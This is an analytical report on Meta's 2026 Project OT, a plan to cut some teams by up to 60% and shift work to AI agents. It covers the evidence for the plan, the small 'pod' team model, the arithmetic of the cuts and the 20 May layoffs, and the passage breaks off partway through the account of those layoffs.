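# Meta's Project OT: the 2026 plan to cut some teams by 60% and give the work to AI agents, and its reversal

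## Meta's workforce before the plan, and how the plan became known

Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, was Meta's 2026 plan to rebuild its teams around AI. Many teams would have fewer people, and AI systems would do much of the work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior executives drew up the plan at a retreat in Hawaii in January. They looked at scenarios that would shrink some teams by as much as 60%, and they scheduled layoffs for May and November. On 20 May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. Zuckerberg had called off planning for the November round the night before, and that round never took place. Employees and outsiders learned parts of this during the spring, but the plan itself became public only on 26 August 2026, when Reuters published an investigation by Katie Paul.

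### The company and its costs

Meta runs Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads. People mostly use these apps for free, and Meta makes nearly all its money from ads in them. A second, much smaller business, Reality Labs, makes Quest headsets and Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to *Meta Platforms, Inc*, edgar.tools' summary of the company's annual filing.

Meta (2026) reported 78,865 employees on 31 December 2025 in the fourth-quarter results it filed with the US securities regulator in January. That was 6% more than a year earlier. In its second-quarter results (2026), the company reported 75,472 employees on 30 June 2026, but that count still included about 8,000 people whose jobs it had cut in May. Without them, Meta had roughly 67,500 employees, 14% fewer than at the start of the year.

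Meta was very profitable when it began Project OT, with operating income up 20% in 2025 to $83.3 billion. But it was also spending heavily on data centres and chips for AI. Capital expenditure, the money a company spends on buildings and equipment, came to $72.22 billion in 2025. In April 2026 Meta raised its forecast for the year to between $125 billion and $145 billion, as Paul and Babu reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (2026). Free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell from $14.08 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026.

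Meta was looking for savings before Project OT. In November 2025, at an earlier meeting at his Hawaii compound, Zuckerberg asked executives to find cuts of 10% across the 2026 budget, according to a Bloomberg story that Fortune (2025) summarised. Meta later described Project OT as partly an effort to cut costs. A layoff at Meta in 2026 is therefore not, on its own, evidence that an AI system had taken over anyone's work, because the company had reason to shrink its payroll whether or not the technology was ready.

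### What an AI agent does

Project OT depended on AI agents, which differ from the chatbots most people know. Suppose a login page rejects every password that contains an accented letter. An engineer can describe the fault to a chatbot and get back an explanation and a few corrected lines of code, but still has to find the right file, paste in the lines, run the tests and submit the change. An agent given the fault report searches the company's code, edits the file, runs the tests, tries something different if one fails, and submits the change for a person to check. Both may use the same language model, but the agent also has access to the company's tools and permission to keep going without a new instruction at each step.

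Meta's employees had worked with simpler assistants for some time. The company presented internal chatbots and a productivity assistant named Metamate at a staff meeting in June 2023 (Fortune, 2023). By March 2026 Meta counted the use of AI tools in performance reviews, and it put its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, in charge of getting the whole workforce to use them more, according to Semafor's *Meta ramps up AI adoption push* (2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal story. In a memo that Business Today (2026) quoted in late May, Bosworth wrote that agents do the work and "our role is to direct, review and help them improve." He added that people would soon not need to be involved at all in some tasks.

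This step makes a much smaller team conceivable. Someone using a chatbot still has to carry each task through, whereas the number of people needed to work with agents depends largely on how long it takes to check the agents' work. If one engineer can check what several agents produce, four people might do what a dozen did before. Zuckerberg had said in January that he was starting to see a "single very talented person" complete projects that used to require big teams, according to Infinity Compliance's *Meta Platforms plans sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount*, a copy of a Reuters story from March. But if the checking is slow, or the agents cause damage that people have to repair, much of the saving disappears.

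### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Meta had made deep cuts before. From late 2022 to early 2023 it laid off about 25% of its staff, according to Arise TV's *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, and it removed managers in the same period. It then resumed hiring. Gergely Orosz writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that headcount had returned to its 2022 level by 2025, and he wonders what the point of the layoffs had been. Headcount alone can't answer that, because Meta may well have hired different people for different work. Layoffs also continued while the company grew. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) describes frequent rounds since early 2025.

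One human-resources executive projected that the Project OT layoffs would be as big as those of 2022 and 2023, or bigger. A cut of that size, a quarter of Meta's 78,865 employees, would be just under 20,000 people. The May round cut about 8,000 jobs, so on that projection more than half of the cuts were still to come when Zuckerberg stopped the planning. This calculation relies on a single executive's estimate, however, and Meta's leaders dropped the November round before they had worked out how many people would lose their jobs.

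### How the plan came out

Reuters published the first report on Friday 13 March. Citing three unnamed people, it reported that Meta was planning to lay off as much as 20% of its staff, according to the summary in SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026); other summaries give the figure as "20% or more". The layoffs were meant to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and prepare the company for more automated work. Meta had not decided their size or date. Its spokesman Andy Stone dismissed the story as "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches", as quoted in Business Chief's *Why Meta May Consider Workforce Cuts Amid AI Push*.

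A month later the company announced in an internal memo that it would lay off around 10% of its workforce in May. Reuters reported in April that Meta planned further reductions later in the year. On 18 May Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, wrote to staff that 7,000 employees would move to new jobs related to AI, and promised a "flatter" structure with "smaller teams", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). On 20 May a spokesperson, Erica Sackin, confirmed to the US broadcaster NPR that the people being laid off had received notice, as Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reported. By early summer the layoffs and transfers were public knowledge, but nobody outside Meta knew the project's name, the 60% scenarios, or that Zuckerberg had cancelled the second round.

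Paul's Reuters report, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on conversations with more than 20 people with knowledge of Meta's inner workings, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*. Reuters gives the source of each of its main claims, so they can be sorted by source. Meta also sent Reuters a reply, which Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* and The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* both describe in some detail.

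| What Reuters reported | Evidence | Meta's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under Project OT, smaller teams would oversee AI workers | One planning document and three unnamed people | Confirmed the project; described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priority work |
| Executives explored cuts of up to 60% in many teams | Two of those three people | Confirmed the figure for the most drastic scenarios in some teams; declined to name the teams |
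| The restructuring would come in two rounds, in May and November | Internal planning documents | Confirmed |
| Layoffs might match or exceed the earlier 25% | One document, with one executive's projection | No known confirmation |
| Zuckerberg called off the November planning on 19 May | One internal document | Acknowledged that a second round had been part of the plan |
| Executives admired the way AI start-ups in Asia organised themselves | Three unnamed people | Naomi Gleit, head of product, said on the record that practices in the Singapore office had inspired some US teams |
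| Agents produced far more code but few more features | Internal posts and data | Declined to comment |

The evidence for the first three rows is strong for reporting on a secret plan, because Meta had every reason to deny them and didn't. How serious the plan was remains in dispute. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced by Outlook Business, Meta said that it had "asked some teams to conduct a scenario planning exercise" and that nobody had assumed it would go ahead with every scenario. It said that several major units took no part, that the scenarios always allowed for redeployment (moving people to other units instead of laying them off), and that it never meant to cut 60% of the whole company. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) reports that Meta admitted the second round but treated the harsher cuts as possibilities under consideration.

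Both descriptions can be true. Meta set two dates for layoffs and carried out the first round on time, so the planning was more than an exercise. But nothing in the reporting shows that Zuckerberg had approved the scenario of a 60% cut for any particular team. The safest reading is that Meta had decided to restructure in two rounds but not how large the second would be.

The 25% projection comes from one executive in one document, and retellings tend to make it sound more certain than it is. Orosz goes further and suspects that Meta was planning to lay off 30 to 40% of the company. He says this is only his suspicion, and no document or named person supports it.

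Another reason for caution is that outsiders have only Reuters' description of nearly all the internal documents. The unnamed sources may also have had grievances, since people who talk to reporters during layoffs are probably unhappier than their colleagues. The many articles that followed from 26 August mostly retell the same investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), for instance, is a blog post that relies on Reuters for its account of the plan. The evidence that does not come through Reuters (Meta's headcount figures, Gale's memo, the confirmation to NPR) concerns the layoffs and transfers that took place. The only evidence for the plan itself is Paul's investigation and Meta's reply to it.

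Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind on 19 May, and Meta declined to make him available for comment. Reuters did report that by then employees were in revolt and internal data on the agents looked disappointing. These may have been the causes, but that is an inference from the timing.

### Events from January to September 2026

- January: Zuckerberg and his senior executives draw up Project OT at their annual retreat in Hawaii.
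- 13 March: Reuters reports that Meta is planning large layoffs; Meta calls the report speculative.
- 24 March: News comes out that Bosworth will oversee the adoption of AI across the workforce.
- April: Meta announces the 10% cut for May and, by the account of SmarterArticles, tells US employees that it will record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents.
- 18 May: Gale tells staff that 7,000 people will move to AI-related jobs.
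- 19 May: Zuckerberg calls off the planning for the November round.
- 20 May: Meta lays off about 8,000 people.
- 13 June: Paul and Babu's report appears, in which Zuckerberg admits "mistakes" in the shift to AI.
- 24 June: IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reports that Meta has paused the activity tracking.
- July: Zuckerberg tells a staff meeting that AI agents have not progressed as fast as he expected.
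- 11 August: Chan and Ortutay report, in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026), on his public essay about AI.
- 26 August: Reuters publishes its investigation of Project OT.
- September: Meta asks managers to return.

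## The small-team model Meta tried first

Meta was already trying very small teams in 2025, before Zuckerberg and his executives drew up Project OT in Hawaii. The idea came partly from start-ups. Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, travelled to Asia that year and admired how start-ups there had built their organisation charts around AI, according to three people familiar with the trips. Meta's executives also commissioned their own research into how AI start-ups organise themselves and set up pilot projects to find out what being "AI-native" would mean at Meta. Gergely Orosz, who quotes this part of the Reuters report, has a hunch that Zuckerberg fears losing to a start-up the way Myspace lost to Facebook despite having twice as many employees.

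Gleit told Reuters in June 2026 that she had spent "quite a bit of time" in Singapore, that practices at Meta's office there had "inspired some of the teams in California and New York", and that many of the ideas were bottom-up, The Next Web reports. The last claim has some support. In February 2026, several experienced product managers at Meta began calling themselves "AI Builders" although their official titles had not changed, Sharma wrote on the site SightsinPlus. But executives had been promoting the model for months by then, so these managers may have been following their lead.

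One Project OT document described an AI-native company as one where "AI-ready tools and agents interact, workflows are automated, new builds are AI-first." *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters findings, adds that the term also covered selling AI agents to other companies, which Meta began doing in June 2026. Nothing in that description requires small teams, which Meta tried separately.

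### Archibong's pilot

In 2025 Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, set up five teams, each with two or three engineers, a designer and AI tools. Meta's product teams traditionally planned in six-month cycles, but Archibong's teams had to build prototypes in four-week sprints, according to TechSpot. If each team built one prototype per sprint, the five teams could produce about thirty in six months.

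In the post announcing the pilot, Archibong compared it to the fast break in basketball, which lets a side "take more shots – and better ones". The reasoning was that AI tools make it easier to explore ideas. The post, as quoted by Arise TV, also called the approach "the winning strategy" for an AI-first era, a prediction made when the teams were only starting.

Meta does not seem to have published any results from the pilot, and the press accounts don't report any. Outsiders don't know how many prototypes the teams finished, how many became products, or how the same people would have done under the old system. Even so, by October Meta was encouraging other teams to adopt the model.

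Even a good result would have settled only part of the question. A prototype has few users or none, so nobody has to keep it running at night, answer complaints or fit it into years of older code. More prototypes don't necessarily lead to better products, either. *Scale Without Sluggishness*, an essay on Meta's recent run of new apps in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argues that once AI has made apps cheap to build, the hard parts are distribution and knowing what to build. Meta can promote a new app to an enormous audience, but many of its standalone apps have failed, including Poke, Slingshot and Lasso. Stories and Reels succeeded as features inside apps that people already used.

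Meta later published an account of a different small team. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers used an AI agent to build Forum, a new app for Facebook groups. The team judged its success by changes that passed the tests and survived review, not by the volume of code. The agent handled some stages on its own, while others still needed an engineer in every round. Meta is showcasing its own work, but the paper is reasonable evidence that a small team with an agent can launch a new app there. It is weaker evidence about pods that take over an existing product from a larger team, because Forum's engineers started from scratch.

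### The AI-Native Playbook

An internal post titled "AI-Native Playbook" described the model to Meta's employees. The most visible change was to team size. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become pods of three to five people. Taken literally, this would cut a team by between 50% (from 10 people to five) and 85% (from 20 to three). Orosz concludes from an internal slide comparing "traditional" with "AI-native" teams that Meta's leaders meant to reach their 60% cuts this way.

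But one can't infer job cuts from the number of pods, because a company can form pods without cutting anyone, for instance by splitting 20 people into five pods of four. In early 2026, Meta gave about 1,000 employees in a Reality Labs developer-tools department the titles AI Builder, AI Pod Lead or AI Org Lead. Meta said that it was keeping team sizes the same and that layoffs in Reality Labs at the same time were unrelated to the change, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*.

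Everyone in a pod would have the same title, "builder", whether they had worked as an engineer, a designer or a product manager. In a traditional team, the product manager writes a specification, the designer draws the screens and the engineers write the code, and work can wait at every handover. Jagjit Chawla, who is in charge of product management for Facebook's feed, Reels and search, says AI has changed the product manager's part. In remarks quoted by MBI Deep Dives, he says that a paragraph and a prototype have replaced the detailed document a product manager at Meta wrote two years ago, and that the product manager now sits with the engineers and judges whether the results are good. He thinks "a pod of five people" can do this at a very different pace. But he talks about product managers and engineers as separate people with separate skills, whereas Meta's pods would merge their jobs.

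The playbook would also remove layers of middle management. Part of a middle manager's job is to pass information upwards, which Chawla compares to a compression algorithm. The engineer knows what is in the code, a manager summarises it, and an executive with 50 projects gets "a small sliver of information" about each. Chawla now has agents that read the latest code changes, emails, chats and documents and report on progress and gaps. They sometimes made things up or got the priorities wrong, and a related tool that suggests comments on documents became accurate only after months of correction. Better summaries also don't replace the coaching, performance ratings and dispute resolution that middle managers provide.

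The last change, Engadget reports, was that "agent-assisted analysis" would help set day-to-day priorities. The phrase is vague, but Chawla gives an example of what it could mean, using an invented question about how many views of Reels videos come from people who follow the creator. The data-science team used to need at least 24 hours to answer such a question. An analytics agent now does it in five minutes, during the meeting. For a reliable answer, Chawla tells the agent to start from queries that the responsible data scientist has already written. The speed therefore depends on a specialist's earlier work, and a pod that had lost its data scientist might slowly run out of good queries to copy.

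### One manager for 30 to 50 people

With fewer managers, each remaining manager oversees more people. An internal announcement introduced a "village approach", in which the head of a unit oversees 30 to 50 people and pod leads run the daily work without formal authority as managers. Human-resources staff and "AI systems" would support the unit heads. Meta declined to explain what the AI systems were, but it told Reuters that people, not AI, decided on ratings and promotions.

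If the head of a 40-person village, made up of ten pods of four, spends half an hour a week with each person, that takes 20 hours, or half a working week. Meeting only the ten pod leads would take five hours, but the head would then depend on the leads to know how the other 30 people are doing, and the leads have no formal role in evaluating them. One employee who managed a pod complained in an internal post of getting no manager training, and added, "I'm not getting access to ratings & manager tools." Such a lead is responsible for the pod's work but has few ways to respond if a colleague ignores a request.

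Meta chose the top of this range for Applied AI, a new engineering division that would produce data for training its models. The division would have one manager for every 50 individual contributors (employees who manage nobody), according to LeadDev's *Meta's new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026). James Stanier, a technology chief at the software company Nordhealth, told LeadDev that a manager with 50 people would become a terrible bottleneck if every question went through them. Stanier thinks a team that size needs a clear owner for each decision, written communication that everyone can find, and a manager who concentrates on the two or three most critical matters. Pod leads could own those decisions, but they would need more authority than the village approach gave them. By September Meta was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like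 to lead teams again, according to Tronco's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (2026).

At least 11 Meta units, including engineering and research teams, had pods by June 2026, according to Politis. The model had spread quickly, though no results from it had been published. The count doesn't show how many people worked in pods or how many of the units had shrunk.

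### The case for very small teams, and Orosz's objections

Small teams are attractive mainly because their members spend less time keeping each other informed. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 people form 105 pairs and four people form six. Not every pair needs a separate conversation, but the difference is still large, and four people can often settle a question in one short meeting. Orosz accepts this argument and thinks very small teams can suit senior engineers who have sound judgement, know their area extremely well and no longer care much about professional growth.

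Some of the saving disappears if the pods depend on each other. Carlson, in *Where the Pod Went*, points out that software companies have adopted agents everywhere without replacing the ways separate teams used to coordinate. In a team of 20, a manager would probably notice if two people changed the same login page in incompatible ways. If Meta splits that team into five pods, somebody still has to make sure that two pods don't do the same.

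Orosz's objections are mostly about what a team loses when it shrinks, starting with knowledge. People who leave take their knowledge of the team's systems with them, and Meta may be unusually vulnerable to this. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) repeats his 2022 description of a company with surprisingly little documentation, few code comments and few automated tests. An agent can't read what engineers never wrote down. Without tests, it also has trouble checking its own changes, and Guo and colleagues write that how much work they can safely give an agent depends on how far they trust the automatic checks. Meta may have improved its testing since 2022, and Chawla says that Meta documents its product experiments very well, so agents have plenty to read about those.

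A simpler problem is that small teams cope badly with absences. If three people are out at once because of holiday, illness or an appointment, a team of 15 is barely affected, but a pod of five is down to two people and a pod of three has nobody left.

Small teams also have less spare time for work that isn't urgent, which is where Orosz thinks new ideas often come from. Junior engineers also have fewer colleagues to learn from. On a large team they get feedback from several people, but in a pod they may spend most of the day with an AI tool whose judgement Orosz questions. A pod of experienced engineers can manage without mentoring for years, but eventually the company has to replace them.

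### On-call duty with four engineers and with eight

Online services break at all hours, so engineers take turns being on call. During a shift, which often lasts a week, one engineer has to respond to every alert, day or night. Orosz thinks a healthy rota needs at least six engineers if the person on call is to work mainly on alerts and stability. Comparing two teams with one-week shifts shows why.

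| | Four engineers | Eight engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks on call per engineer each year | 13 | 6.5 |
| Weeks on call after one engineer leaves | about 17 | about 7.5 |
| Share of the team's working time that on-call duty takes up | 25% | 12.5% |
| Weeks on duty per engineer if every shift also needs a backup | 26 | 13 |

The share of working time assumes that the engineer on call does nothing else that week, which is too pessimistic for a quiet service. Shifts on a quiet service are easier, but just as frequent.

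Pods can also be smaller than four engineers. Archibong's teams had two or three, and in a team of two, each engineer would be on call every other week. Two pods of four could share a rota, so that each engineer was on call one week in eight, but many of the alerts that woke them would concern code the other pod wrote. Agents might take over part of the on-call work, and Guo and colleagues already use them to help find the causes of faults in Forum. Whether a pod's rota is sustainable depends on how many alerts agents can resolve without waking anyone. LeadDev's *Meta tried to shrink engineering teams around AI* (2026) recommends teams of five to eight people, and says that making teams smaller should be the last step.

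### Start-ups that grew and a company that shrinks

Very small teams seem to work in some young companies. At Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, engineers own whole features and run their own agents, without product managers or formal pods. Carlson writes that Cursor kept this pattern while growing from about 50 people to about 300 by mid-2026. Orosz mentions a 70-engineer start-up that puts one engineer in charge of each project and says this works well.

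Meta, by contrast, was shrinking existing teams. A start-up that has only ever had four engineers has a product that four engineers could build, and they know why they built it that way. When a large company cuts a team from 15 people to four, those four inherit everything the 15 built, along with the users who rely on it. Unless the company also shuts some of it down, each engineer becomes responsible for almost four times as much code. Agents have to make up the difference immediately, whereas a start-up can wait to take on more work until its tools are good enough.

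Engineers who join a tiny start-up have chosen to work that way, but a specialist whom Meta turns into a builder may not have, and may have just watched several colleagues leave. Orosz stresses that the AI-native companies with small teams adopted this way of working gradually and without mass layoffs, while Meta wanted to do it within about a year.

The trips to Asia were a poor way to find out whether the model would transfer. Executives tend to visit start-ups that are doing well, not ones that failed because two people fell ill or nobody understood the code. Meta's Singapore office would be a better guide because its teams belong to the same large company, but there seem to be no public figures on how they performed. A fair test would have given several pods an existing product for a year, including on-call duty, and compared them with similar teams of the old size. Archibong's pilot,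 with its prototypes and four-week sprints, was much closer to start-up work than to most work at Meta.

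## The plan to cut some teams by 60%

There is no sign that Meta ran such a test before Zuckerberg and his executives drew up Project OT in January 2026. Zuckerberg later told staff that they had hurried because, when the planning began, "our top people" worried that Meta wouldn't adapt fast enough, and executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Marneedi (2026), in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective*, quotes these remarks from a Reuters report on a July staff meeting and complains that Meta's management relies on "vibes". The complaint is a little unfair, since anyone planning November's teams in January has to guess how good agents will be by then. But Meta could have made the second round of cuts depend on what the agents achieved after the first, and no such condition is known.

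One planning document called the smaller groups of people who would oversee the agents "talent-dense", meaning that a high proportion of the remaining staff would be exceptionally able. Meta therefore had to decide how much to shrink each team and who was good enough to stay.

### What the 60% measured

Paul wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* that executives "explored slashing many teams across Meta by as much as 60 percent", according to two people familiar with the project. So 60% was the largest cut considered for certain teams, not a target for the whole company. It referred to the reduction in a team's size, which can be very different from the share of its members who lose their jobs.

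In a hypothetical team with 20 posts, two of them vacant, a 60% cut would remove 12 posts. Meta might close the two vacancies, move five people to another unit, push out one person with a poor rating and lay off four. The team would shrink by 60%, but Meta would lay off only four of its 18 employees, or 22%.

Some headlines left out this distinction. The Israeli news site ynet headlined its story *צוקרברג תכנן לפטר 60% מהעובדים בצוותי מטא* (וולמן, 2026), which means "Zuckerberg planned to fire 60% of the employees in Meta's teams". Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March, so firing 60% of them would have meant dismissing about 46,800 people, almost six times as many as Meta laid off in May. Neither Reuters' sources nor Meta described a plan of that size. The summary below the ynet headline more accurately refers to agents replacing the work of thousands of employees.

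Reuters and Meta differ over how many teams faced the most drastic scenario. Reuters' sources said "many" and Meta said "some", but both words could fit the same facts. If Meta's teams average 15 people, it has around 5,000 teams, and 200 would be many to the people planning the cuts but only 4% of the total.

### Four ways to shrink a team

Meta planned to shrink teams through layoffs, but also by moving people to other units, closing open positions and pushing out people it considered poor performers.

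Redeployment moves employees from one team to another, so Meta's headcount and salary costs stay the same. It can, however, spare Meta from hiring for the new unit. A team that loses an engineer this way is affected much as it would be by a layoff, because it still has to do the work without the person who understood it.

Meta closed 6,000 open roles in the spring, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). That is a large number compared with the 8,000 layoffs, but closing those roles took nobody off the payroll. It isn't clear whether the planners measured the 60% cut against a team's current staff or against all its approved positions, including vacant ones. If they included vacancies, a team with many of them could get part of the way to the target before anyone left.

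Meta had used performance ratings to choose people for layoffs before. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Zuckerberg insisted a new round would affect only the lowest-performing employees and would let Meta "bring new people in". Under Project OT, hiring replacements would have defeated the purpose. Exits after poor ratings are also harder for outsiders to count, because the team shrinks without Meta having to announce a layoff.

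### Two rounds, six months apart

Meta's reason for wanting two rounds isn't known. A six-month gap would have let managers see how the smaller teams coped before shrinking them again. It would also have left employees who kept their jobs in May wondering whether they would lose them in November, particularly after Reuters reported in April that more cuts would follow.

Two successive 30% cuts would shrink a team by 51%, not 60%, because the second applies to a smaller team. If Meta cut a team of 20 by 30% in May, 14 people would remain, and another 30% cut in November would leave about ten. To reach 60%, Meta would have to cut 43% of the remaining 14 in November, leaving eight.

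Some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May through transfers and layoffs, according to TechSpot. Orosz puts the reduction in some teams at 30 to 40% and writes that they struggled with their workloads. Even the hardest-hit teams were thus between half and two-thirds of the way to the 60% cut in the most drastic scenario when Zuckerberg stopped the planning for November.

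### How much of the company would have gone

The human-resources executive wrote that the layoffs would be "as big as or bigger than" the 25% of 2022 and 2023, but Orosz says only that they would be bigger. Reuters distinguishes the people who would lose their jobs from those who would get roles in new units, so the projection seems to cover only layoffs.

Meta would shrink by 25%, before any redeployment, if about 42% of its staff (0.25 / 0.6) worked in teams facing the most drastic scenario, a 60% cut, and all other teams stayed the same size. Based on the headcount at the end of March, those teams would have about 32,500 people, of whom 19,500 would leave.

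Redeployment raises this share. If Meta moves a fraction *r* of the people who leave those teams to other internal jobs, it lays off only 0.6*s*(1 − *r*) of its staff. In May, Meta moved about 7,000 people and laid off about 8,000, so *r* was about 0.47. The last column of the table uses this value of *r* for the whole plan.

| Layoffs as a share of Meta's staff | Share of staff in teams cut by 60%, with no redeployment | People in those teams | Share of staff in such teams, with redeployment as in May |
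| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17% | 13,000 | 31% |
| 25% | 42% | 32,500 | 78% |
| 30% | 50% | 39,000 | 94% |
| 40% | 67% | 52,000 | 125% (impossible) |

A 25% layoff with as much redeployment as in May would have required more than three-quarters of Meta's staff to be in teams cut by 60%. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's insistence that several major units took no part in the exercise. The executive may have expected Meta to redeploy far fewer people in November, or may have overestimated the layoffs.

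Milder cuts elsewhere could also have made up part of the total. Suppose a fifth of the staff worked in teams cut by 60%, and another three-fifths in teams cut by about 22%. With no redeployment, the company would again shrink by 25%, although most of the affected teams would have lost far less than 60% of their staff. Readers therefore can't infer how many teams faced a 60% cut from the 25% projection, or how large the layoffs would have been from the 60% figure.

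The table also makes the upper end of Orosz's guess, a layoff of 30 to 40% of the company, look unlikely. Even if Meta had redeployed nobody, a 40% layoff would have required two-thirds of the staff to be in teams cut by the maximum of 60%. A 30% layoff would have been possible if many teams had taken part and few people had been redeployed, but Meta intended to redeploy people from the start. Orosz may still be right that the leaders were considering more than 25%.

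### What one pod per team would mean

The playbook's pod size of three to five people is another check on the 60% figure. A 60% cut would leave four people from a team of ten, enough for one pod, and eight from a team of 20, enough for two pods of four. Replacing the team of 20 with a single pod would mean a cut of 75 to 85%, well beyond the most drastic scenario Meta has confirmed.

Orosz read the internal slide to mean that Meta would reach its 60% cuts by turning teams of 10 to 20 into single pods. That fits teams of around ten, but replacing a team of 20 with one pod of four would cut it by 80%. Either the larger teams would have become two pods, or the slide showed an ideal that went further than the scenarios. If Meta had replaced every team of 20 with one pod of four, it would have needed only 31% of its staff in such teams to shrink by a quarter.

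If a team goes from ten people to four and keeps all its work, output per person has to rise to 2.5 times what it was. If a team of 20 becomes one pod of four, it has to rise to five times. Meta could have needed a smaller increase if it dropped some projects, and Orosz points out that big teams also do things such as recruiting events and technical blog posts, which a pod might stop doing. But for a product with the same features and number of users, agents would have had to supply most of that increase within a year.

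### Choosing and paying the people who stay

Before Project OT, Meta's executives had argued for small groups of very able people. In October 2025 Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, defended about 600 job cuts there by writing that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each remaining person would be "more load-bearing", according to Fortune (2025). Project OT extended this argument, which doesn't depend on AI agents, to teams across the company and added that AI would do much of the work of the people who left.

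If each person does more of the work, a mistake about whom to keep does more harm. TechSpot reports that Meta's human-resources staff created a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", with a hypothetical category called "10X Performer". The term "10X" comes from a long-standing belief in the software industry that the best programmers get ten times as much done as ordinary ones.

This belief would appeal to someone planning a 60% cut. If nine people on a team of ten each produce one unit of work and the tenth produces ten, the team produces 19 units. Meta could keep the tenth person and three others and still get 13 units, or 68% of the output from 40% of the staff. If it kept four of the others instead, it would get four units, or 21%.

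But the example only works if each person's output doesn't depend on their colleagues, which is often not the case in software. An engineer may write features quickly because one colleague answers the alerts and another reviews the code carefully. If Meta laid off those two, the engineer might slow down. Meta would also have had to keep the top performers it identified, who usually have the most job offers. Orosz argues that large layoffs drive the best employees to leave, because very few people feel safe afterward.

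Meta intended to spend part of the savings from the job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers, according to people familiar with the planning whom TechSpot cites. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, relays a 2025 Wired report that Zuckerberg had hired AI executives for as much as $300 million over four years. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false.

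If the Wired figure was right for even one person, that person's package would cost Meta $75 million a year. If an ordinary employee costs Meta $300,000 a year, which is an assumption and not a figure from Meta, it would take 250 job cuts to pay for that one hire. The savings from some of the layoffs would then have gone to new hires' pay instead of lowering Meta's total spending on staff. The pay could still be rational, because a better AI model could be worth far more to Meta than $75 million.

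On the same assumption, laying off 19,500 people would have saved just under $6 billion a year, or 4 to 5% of the capital expenditure Meta forecast for 2026. Even if each employee cost twice as much, the savings would have covered less than a tenth of it. Layoffs could therefore relieve only a little of the pressure that AI spending put on Meta's cash.

### Meta's reply to Reuters

Meta confirmed the 60% scenarios for some teams but said that they excluded several major units, that redeployment was always an option, and that it never intended a cut of that size across the company. Politis reports that the priority work Meta wanted to move people to included producing training data for its AI models.

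In a statement that Outlook Business reproduces, Meta said that the teams had examined "the potential impact of redeployments, open role closures and cuts". That list does not include pushing out poor performers. Meta said that thousands of employees moved to newly created teams as a result, and that nobody had assumed it would carry out every scenario.

Meta's leaders had not yet worked out how many jobs the November round would cut when they dropped it, The Next Web reports. The human-resources executive could still have estimated a total before anyone drew up a list, but the projection looks rougher as a result. After about 8,000 layoffs in May, cutting 25% of staff in total would have meant some 11,500 more in November, or about one in six of the remaining employees.

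Meta's denial that it wanted to cut 60% of the company is believable, but Reuters hadn't claimed that it did. It is more informative that Meta excluded major units, because this limits how much of the company the drastic scenarios could have covered. The size of that limit depends on which units were excluded, and Meta won't say. If they employed 30% of the staff, a 25% layoff would still have been possible with little redeployment. If they employed 60%, it wouldn't have been, even with the maximum cut in every other team.

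Companies model many things they never do. A bank may calculate what would happen to its loans if house prices fell by 60%, but it has no control over house prices. Meta's executives were modelling a decision of their own, so their scenarios are better evidence of what they were willing to do.

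## The layoffs of 20 May 2026

In the only round it carried out, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, closed about 6,000 open positions and moved about 7,000 people to other jobs. Employees had known for almost ten weeks that cuts like these might come, because Reuters reported the plans twice before Meta confirmed them.

### Two leaks and a memo

On 13 March, Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the layoffs could affect 20% or more of the company, which meant at least 15,800 people. Two of their three sources said that top executives had already told other senior leaders to start planning cuts. If those two were right, preparations were under way when Andy Stone dismissed the report as speculative. His reply was defensible only in that nobody had set a number.

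The report alarmed staff. Executives gave senior managers talking points to prepare people for jobs that would "evolve" because of AI, according to a document that Reuters saw and Politis describes. That fairly described what happened to the 7,000 people Meta moved, but it was misleading for the 8,000 it laid off. Managers may not have known which jobs would go, though some who received the talking points may also have been planning the cuts.

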